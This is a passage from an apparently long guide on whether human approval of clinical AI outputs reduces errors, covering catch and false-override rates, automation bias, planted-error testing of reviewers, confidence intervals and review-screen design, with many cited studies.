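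A clinic can't measure *c* and *f* just by counting how often reviewers change the output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI models and people extracted hospital quality data from records. Nearly half of the disagreements were human errors. Someone other than the reviewer has to establish the right answer before the clinic can count a change as a catch or a false override.

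### When a caught error stays wrong

The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it properly, which doesn't always happen. In a test that *EduPanel* (2026) describes, experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the instances where the AI was wrong, hardly more often than when it was right (17%).

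Sending an output back to the AI may leave the error in place or introduce new problems. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports on clinical AI systems that worked through cases in stages. After a structured correction, the system resolved the original error by the next stage in 67% to 79% of cases, depending on the source of the data. After a rejection without a correction, it did so in 16% to 32% of cases, little different from the 24% with no intervention. New potentially unsafe problems followed about three in ten structured corrections, compared with 16% of cases where nobody intervened.

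If reviewers catch 60% of errors but only three quarters of those are corrected properly, the effective catch rate is 45%. With the weaker AI in the table, the residual error rate would then be about 4.7%, barely below the AI's 5%. Reviewers should therefore check a revised output as carefully as the original, or write the correction themselves.

### Weighting errors by severity

The calculation so far counts a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose as one error each, and it leaves out the cost of review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that review is worthwhile when it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. In the 5% example, review prevents 11 errors per 1,000 outputs, or one for every 91 reviews. If each review takes two minutes, preventing one error takes about three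 hours of the reviewer's time, which is much easier to justify for an error that would have put someone in hospital than for a typing mistake.

Weighting errors by their harm can change the conclusion about whether a gate helps. With the stronger AI, the reviewer corrected 6 errors but spoiled about 20 outputs through false overrides. The gate still reduces total harm if the average corrected error would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as the average false override.

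Suppose one of that AI's ten errors is grave and counts as 100 units of harm, and the others count as one each. Without review, the total is 109 units per 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer catches 60% of both kinds, and the false overrides are all minor, the total drops to about 63. The gate more than doubles the number of errors but still removes over two fifths of the harm, almost entirely because the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the grave error.

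This result depends on whether reviewers catch the grave errors. If they caught only 20% of them, the total would be 103 units and the gate would achieve almost nothing. Such a low rate is plausible. Omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors in the tests by Wu and colleagues, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal work, argues that reviewers can find an omission only by redoing the task. A clinic should therefore estimate a separate catch rate for its most dangerous errors, since an overall rate may mostly reflect trivial ones.

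False overrides can also be grave, as when a physician deletes a correct recommendation for an urgent referral. If one in 50 false overrides were grave in the example with a 60% catch rate, the total would rise from 63 units to about 103.

The weights are a matter of judgement. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action on a nine-point scale, and counted an error as severe only if all three agreed. A clinic could use a simpler version, as long as it sets the weights before it sees how the gate performs. Otherwise managers may be tempted to choose weights that justify a gate they already have.

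### Errors that the reviewer shares with the AI

Reviewers will usually approve a wrong answer that they would have given themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, physicians who never saw the AI's wrong diagnosis made the same mistake in 19 of 47 cases (40%). When the AI showed physicians its wrong diagnosis, 57% made the same mistake.

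If reviewers would make 40% of the AI's mistakes themselves, their catch rate can't exceed 60%. Automation bias can lower it further, because some reviewers who would have got a case right on their own adopt the AI's wrong answer.

A clinic can raise this limit by choosing reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes from the AI, such as a pharmacist for drafts about medication, or a nurse who has met the patient. People and AI often make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding every AI recommendation to physicians' own plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the AI's advice. They also found that AI systems checked each other better when they came from different companies, probably because their errors overlapped less.

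### How the gate's value changes as the AI improves

An approval gate that helps this year may do harm after a software update. In the worked example, the gate went from useful to harmful when the AI's error rate fell from 5% to 1% and the reviewer stayed the same. In practice, reviewers change too. They tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, which lowers *c*. They may also trust the AI more and change fewer correct outputs, which lowers *f*. If *c* fell to 40% and *f* to 0.2%, the residual error rate with the stronger AI would be about 0.8%, compared with 1% without the gate, so the gate would make little difference.

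Paying reviewers for accurate results also becomes less effective as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. When the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also right 99% of the time. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and introduces none is right 99.6% of the time, and so earns almost nothing extra for the careful work.

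In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate when checking stops being worth the time. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, a caught error takes ten minutes to fix, and a missed one adds ten hours of work later. Checking is then worth the time only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that level, if reviewers check for the ideal length of time, the same share of outputs will still contain errors after review however good the AI is, so a better AI saves time without making the work safer. The model assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, so the real threshold would probably be higher.

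A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because organisations often give a better AI more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency where AI triples the number of applications to review while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. A clinic should recalculate the gate's value whenever the model or the volume of work changes, using the number of patients harmed as well as the percentage of wrong outputs.

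## Testing whether reviewers catch errors before launch

Before launch, a clinic can use a planted-error test to estimate how often reviewers correct the AI's errors (the catch rate) and how often they wrongly change correct outputs (the false-override rate). Staff mix known mistakes into a set of otherwise correct AI outputs, and reviewers work through the set as they would on a normal day. Staff can then calculate both rates because they know the right answer to every case.

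### A test with replies to patients

The earlier estimate that physicians miss two thirds of harmful errors came from a test of this kind. Biro and colleagues published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts were faulty.

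Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%), and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% sent it unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited each draft without correcting its error. A clinic that counts edits as evidence of careful checking would therefore overestimate how often its physicians catch errors.

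After the test, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. A manager who had only surveyed them would have wrongly concluded that their review was working.

### Choosing the errors

The errors used to test reviewers should come from a hazard analysis, which lists the ways an output could be wrong and the harm each could do. A clinic that has already rated its AI's actions by harm and reversibility can start from those ratings. For each action that needs approval, staff write down what could go wrong, what would happen to the patient, and where a reviewer could find the information that exposes the mistake. For a draft about a blood thinner, one entry might be a dose that ignores last week's kidney test, which the reviewer could find in the chart.

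The AI's own mistakes are the best test material, because mistakes that staff invent may be easier or harder to spot. To collect them before launch, the clinic can have the AI draft replies that nobody sends and ask a pharmacist or senior physician to check the drafts for errors.

Every planted error should be one that a careful reviewer could find. Two experts who are not taking part in the test can check this by working through the cases without a time limit. If both miss an error, it belongs on the list of problems that human review can't solve, and the clinic needs another safeguard for it.

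The set should include omissions, because they made up most of the severe errors in the tests by Wu and colleagues. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews suggests that omissions can also mislead reviewers. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, apparently because the missing prompts reassured them.

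### Setting up the test

The clinic must decide how often errors appear in the test. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer has to check 200 outputs to meet four errors, which takes almost seven hours at two minutes each. At an error rate of 20%, the reviewer meets four errors in 20 outputs, which take 40 minutes. But frequent errors make reviewers more alert, so the quicker test probably overestimates the catch rate. One compromise is to spread 80 outputs over several days, with errors in 5% of them. A larger organisation could give half its reviewers the 5% set and half the 20% set to measure how much the catch rate depends on the error rate.

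Reviewers should know they are taking part in a test and that some outputs may be wrong, but not how many or which. The cases should appear in a random order that differs between reviewers. It also helps to make two versions of each case, one with a correct AI output and one with a wrong one, and show each reviewer only one version. Other reviewers then judge the same case with a correct output, which prevents an unusually difficult case from making the AI's error look harder to catch than it is. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used this design with radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*.

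The test should give reviewers the same screen, chart access and time per case that they will have after launch. If a nurse will normally have 90 seconds per draft between phone calls, a test in a quiet room with no time limit won't measure how well the nurse catches errors at work. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing tools for patient messages, recommends a separate, secure environment because connecting an unfinished tool to the live record can endanger the record's data. The clinic can copy the screen layout into that environment and use invented patients.

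### Recording changes in both directions

For each case, staff should record the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, followed this procedure with 28 physicians, who diagnosed five cases each. The physicians gave one diagnosis from the admission record, another after seeing the model's ten suggestions, and a final one after reading its reasoning. They couldn't change earlier answers. When the model's list did not contain the right diagnosis, the physicians often did not improve, and some did worse.

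The table shows results from an imaginary test in which 20 reviewers each judge 18 outputs, four of which are wrong. Every case has one right answer.

| AI output | First judgement | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (80 trials) | Right (52) | 26 | 26 |
| Wrong (80 trials) | Wrong (28) | 2 | 26 |
| Correct (280 trials) | Right (210) | 208 | 2 |
| Correct (280 trials) | Wrong (70) | 66 | 4 |

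Across all 360 trials, the AI helped reviewers change 68 wrong judgements to right ones and led them to change 28 right judgements to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 84% overall, but fell from 65% to 35% when the AI was wrong.

The catch rate is 28 out of 80, or 35%, and the false-override rate is 6 out of 280, or about 2.1%. The clinic can calculate the residual error rate from these figures and the AI's error rate in practice, which is usually much lower than in the test. If the AI is wrong in 5% of real cases, the residual error rate is about 5.3%, so review makes the output slightly worse. In the test, where 22% of the AI's outputs were wrong, review reduced the error rate.

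The table also shows two reasons reviewers missed errors. In 26 trials, the reviewer had the right answer but dropped it after seeing the AI's answer, which is automation bias. In another 26, the reviewer was already wrong before seeing the AI's answer. A different screen layout might reduce automation bias, but preventing errors that reviewers would have made on their own would take different reviewers.

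Published studies show why a net figure can mislead. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Overall accuracy rose, although 26 students got worse while 65 improved. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy didn't change, so these reports couldn't separate good influence from bad. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that in the study of Barrett's oesophagus described earlier, 9% of the examiners' changes went from a correct choice to an incorrect one even though the AI's indication was correct. Experienced examiners made such changes more often.

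Asking reviewers for a first judgement may make them examine the AI's output more critically than they would at a real approval gate, because they have already committed to an answer. A clinic can avoid this by having some reviewers judge the cases without AI output while others see the output immediately. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the randomised study behind the earlier figures on shared mistakes, used a version of this design. The software generated suggestions in every consultation but showed them only in some, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the AI's mistake without having seen it.

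### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten simulated ratings correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

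According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for moderately experienced radiologists were 81.3% and 24.8%. Accuracy fell even among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Other studies found that experience protected reviewers better against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

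Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave 20 residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, the figures were 91% and 89%. When the AI set the risk too low for a cancer, the junior residents chose the right step in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was correct.

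Experience therefore helps reviewers catch errors, but how much it helps varies greatly between tasks. A clinic should test the staff who will approve the AI's outputs, and report results for junior and senior staff separately. If senior physicians take the test but medical assistants later do the approving, the results are weak evidence of how well the assistants will catch errors.

More recent trials have put deliberate errors into advice from language models. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for the *NEJM AI* trial described earlier. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the cases contained clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's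 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Blinded physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3% for participants given flawed advice and 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all cases, including three in which neither group saw a planted error. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

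These physicians had over 12 minutes per case, while clinicians in Groningen typically spent about two and a half minutes on a whole reply. The physicians in the trial had 20 hours of AI training, which did not prevent the harm. The trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm, because every participant had received it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then used planted errors to compare two ways of presenting advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which had errors in the recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be large or barely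 noticeable. A clinic could run the same kind of comparison to choose between two designs for its approval gate.

The problem may have more to do with taking advice than with AI. In *Do as AI say* (2021), an experiment cited by Sánchez, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A clinic could check this by including some drafts by junior colleagues that contain similar errors. If reviewers miss those errors too, the clinic should look at how it organises approval, since a better AI interface may not help much.

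### Learning from patients' outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested in two experiments with 223 physicians whether reviewers discover an AI's weaknesses by seeing what happens to patients. The design came from an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, in which internet volunteers had failed to learn from similar evidence.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug was no more effective in one group than in the other, so the labels were meaningless.

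In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. They did not notice that the labels were wrong or that the drug did nothing.

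Because the physicians followed the AI, they also saw little evidence that could count against it. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. Reviewers in a real approval process have a similar problem because they rarely learn what would have happened if they had rejected an output.

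Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments were artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories, so it was reasonable for them to trust the classification at first. Their final ratings are harder to defend because they had seen 60 outcomes by then. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was detectably affected how often they gave the drug. A clinic therefore probably can't use a questionnaire to identify its vulnerable reviewers.

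### How precise a small test can be

Suppose 20 reviewers face four planted errors each, as in the study by Biro and colleagues, and catch 28 of the 80, the same 35% catch rate as in the imaginary test above. The standard error measures how much a result would vary from test to test. The usual formula for it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of trials. Here it is √(0.35 × 0.65/80), or 5.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 10.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 24.5% to 45.5%.

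This calculation treats the trials as independent, like 80 coin tosses, but a thorough reviewer tends to catch several errors and a hurried one may catch none. The table compares a plausible set of results with what independent trials would produce on average.

| Errors caught out of four | Reviewers in the test | Expected if trials were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 7.7 |
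| 2 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

A simple correction is to treat each reviewer as a single observation. The 20 individual catch rates range from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 32.8 points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 7.3 points. With 20 observations, the multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of 15.4 points and an interval from 19.6% to 50.4%.

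The correction can change a decision. If the clinic required a catch rate of at least 50%, the uncorrected interval would show that its reviewers fall short. The corrected interval just reaches 50%, so the evidence that they fall short is weaker.

Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two trials by the same person. In the example, the correction makes the variance (the square of the standard error) about 1.9 times as large, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.3. The 80 trials therefore contain about as much information as 42 independent ones.

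Testing more reviewers therefore narrows the margin of error more than giving each reviewer more errors to catch. Giving each of the 20 reviewers eight errors instead of four would shrink the margin only from 15.4 to 13.9 points, while testing 40 reviewers on four errors each would shrink it to 10.5. With 20 reviewers, the margin would still be about 12 points even if each faced an unlimited number of errors. This applies when the reviewers represent a larger staff. If the same 20 people will do all the approving, the clinic only needs to know how well they perform, so giving each of them more errors is more useful.

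The choice of errors also adds uncertainty. Suppose 12 reviewers (60%) caught the misspelt medicine, 8 (40%) the outdated advice, 5 (25%) the blood clot and 3 (15%) the ketoacidosis. The average catch rate is 35%. If the clinic treats the four errors as a sample of all the mistakes its AI might make, the same calculation with four observations gives an interval from about 4% to 66%. The test can therefore show that reviewers miss these particular mistakes, but it provides little evidence about how often they would catch others. Including several examples of each dangerous type would be better than including one.

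Larger studies use statistical models to handle these problems. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used a method that allows for similar answers from the same reader, and also tried a correction for having only 20 readers. The study of simulated consultations, which had 260 consultations but only 13 physicians, allowed for differences between physicians and between cases. After adjustment, the physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 17 percentage points more often when they could see it than when they couldn't, but the result was still compatible with no effect.

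False overrides are even harder to measure because they are rare. In the imaginary test, reviewers spoiled 6 of 280 correct outputs, which gives an interval from about 0.8% to 4.6% before correcting for repeated trials by the same person. If reviewers catch 35% of errors and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the gate adds as many errors as it removes when the false-override rate is 1.8%. That rate falls inside the interval, so the test is too small to tell whether the gate helps or harms. The clinic would need to include many more correct outputs, which are easy to produce.

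### From the test to daily practice

Test conditions probably make reviewers look more careful than they are. People who encounter a problem every few minutes have a reason to keep looking, and those who know they are being observed are likely to read more closely. Errors made up 22% of the drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues, 30% of the later ratings in the mammogram study and half of the cases in the trials by Qazi and colleagues. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, whereas radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found cancer in about six women per 1,000. Biro and colleagues suspected that even their test had too few errors to keep physicians alert.

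On the other hand, some participants may try less hard in a simulation because their mistakes can't harm a patient. *Do as AI say* acknowledges this weakness in its own web-based test, which used only eight cases so that enough physicians would finish. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and edited almost all the ones they sent. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, over a third of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. The physicians in the simulation may have been less careful because the patients were fictitious, or the drafts in the live pilots may have needed more work.

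Evidence from real clinics suggests that clinicians miss errors about as often in practice as in simulations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model gave advice on clinicians' notes. Physician reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the records, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final documentation, close to the two thirds of errors that physicians missed in the simulated messages. However, the Kenyan clinicians received advice on their own notes, and a finished draft may be easier to accept.

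Clinicians in live practice also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that accompanied the system's most serious alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these encounters and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. A test that counted only missed errors would not detect this problem, so the analysis needs to give correct outputs as much attention as planted errors.

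A test that lasts an hour or a week also can't show how reviewers will behave after six months of mostly correct outputs. To find out, the clinic needs to keep testing reviewers after launch, for instance by planting errors in live work.

A poor result is more informative than a good one. If reviewers miss most of the dangerous errors when they know they are being tested, the clinic has little reason to expect better on a busy afternoon, and should either redesign the approval step or not use the AI for that task. If they do well, the clinic can introduce the approval step on a small scale and keep checking a sample of approved outputs. After any redesign, it should repeat the test with new errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones.

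## Choosing what the reviewer sees and in what order

If reviewers do badly in a planted-error test, a clinic can change what they see before replacing them. Designers usually intend such changes to reduce automation bias (relying too much on the AI), but reviewers also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds. The AI system had correctly flagged all 100 patients with severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The cardiologists identified only 83.8% of these patients with the AI's results and 79.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A design that only made them more suspicious of the AI would probably have lowered the 83.8% figure.

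The table gives the state of the evidence for six design choices. The times marked as estimates are rough calculations, not measurements.

| Design choice | Does it help reviewers decide correctly? | Extra time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed evidence | From almost none to about 90 seconds |
| Showing an explanation | Mixed evidence, depending on the format | About 30 seconds to read (estimate) |
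| Showing uncertainty | Supported by one trial of a combined display | A few seconds (estimate) |
| Linking claims to sources | Plausible | About 10 seconds per link opened (estimate) |
| Requiring a reason for approval | Plausible | About 15 seconds (estimate) |
| Adding a second reviewer | Plausible for selected cases | Up to a whole second review |

### Judging the case first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, interpreting all later evidence based on it. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the answer gives them something to compare it with. This is a form of cognitive forcing, the use of designs that make people think before they can accept a recommendation.

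*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias when 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

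The clearest recent evidence for having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's advice comes from teaching. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios, six of them with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first as for those who did not (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was sound, the odds were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13), so judging first may have led to fewer correct answers. Half of the advice was misleading, a much higher share than reviewers would see at most approval gates.

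### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether making their own judgment first helps physicians cope when an AI system starts to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with unlimited replays, looked at two graphs of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. Before starting, they learned that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation tests.

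Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds.

The researchers edited the AI's answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three sets of ten. In the last set, they also paired each sound with the graphs of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

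Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing its answers, so the AI was leading people to abandon correct answers. The judge-first group's unassisted accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings can't explain the decline.

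Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2 to 27 points.

Few participants noticed the failure. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes.

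Participants also rated their confidence in their answers and their trust in the AI on five-point scales. In the judge-first group, confidence in the first, unassisted answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI when they disagreed with it.

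Such doubt was reasonable at first. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The AI alone would be right in 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2%, of all cases, and the physician alone in 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. The AI would be right in six out of seven disagreements, so the physician should usually defer to it. Once the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the physician is right in four out of five disagreements, but will keep deferring if they still believe the 96% figure.

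Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is tentative. By the last block, confidence in the final answers and trust in the AI had dropped by about the same amount, 0.35 and 0.37 points. Confidence fell "faster" only in that its decline became statistically detectable earlier.

The experiment has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings, whereas a real system might decline slowly or fail only for some patients, which would probably be harder to notice. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched graphs, so nobody can tell which caused its results, including the gap between the groups. The second and third blocks, where the graphs still matched, are a better guide to an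 ordinary malfunction.

Reviewers' first judgements can also help reveal a drop in the AI's accuracy, even if no reviewer notices it. In the arithmetic above, the physician and the AI disagree in about 22% of cases when the AI is 96% accurate, and in half when its accuracy falls to 50%. Software can count disagreements and alert a manager, but only if reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's answer. A clinic could collect such judgements on a sample of cases, which may also help reviewers keep their skills.

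### When judging first is worth the time

Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output are less likely to agree with the AI, whether it is right or wrong. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it after recording their own diagnoses. For findings on which experts usually agree, those who recorded their diagnoses first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

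If these figures held elsewhere, judging first would raise reviewers' accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lower it by two points when the AI was right. Overall accuracy would improve only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold is a rough illustration, because the differences are small and uncertain. Even with a fairly accurate AI, judging first may be worthwhile if the AI's errors are much more dangerous than the mistakes reviewers make by ignoring it.

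The radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate overall. Other clinicians have been more willing to change their answers. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestions, though they sometimes gave up correct ones. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians gave answers on a case of chest pain and then saw GPT-4's advice, after which their scores rose by about 18 percentage points. Both systems gave written advice, which may be more persuasive than a flag on a list of findings.

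In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 American physicians did better when they saw an AI's analysis before or after making their own judgement. The AI, a version of GPT-4, set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85% on written cases, compared with 82% for those who judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16).

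One possible reason is that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinic that asks physicians for a first judgement should therefore hide it from the AI until the AI has answered.

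The effect of order on reviewing time varies between studies. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, participants took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's output first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image on average in either order. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of lung scans. Showing the AI's output after a first reading added 78 seconds compared with reading unaided, and showing it alongside the scan saved 11 seconds, but neither result was statistically significant.

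A clinic also has to consider how much time it would lose by having reviewers read the images before they see the AI's result. Playford's cardiologists, who saw the AI's result with the images, took 4.5 minutes per ultrasound instead of 6. Most of that saving would probably have disappeared if they had first had to complete a reading without it.

If reviewers had to make a full judgement before seeing an AI-drafted letter, they would have to write the letter themselves. A quicker option is to ask them for one decision before they open the draft, such as whether the patient needs to be seen today. This takes a few seconds and targets the most dangerous errors in the simulated patient messages described earlier, the missed blood clot and the missed ketoacidosis. The adaptation is plausible, but the studies above tested fuller judgements.

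### Explanations

An explanation could help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong answer, or it could make the wrong answer more convincing. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), experiments have shown that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

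The best evidence in favour of explanations is a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

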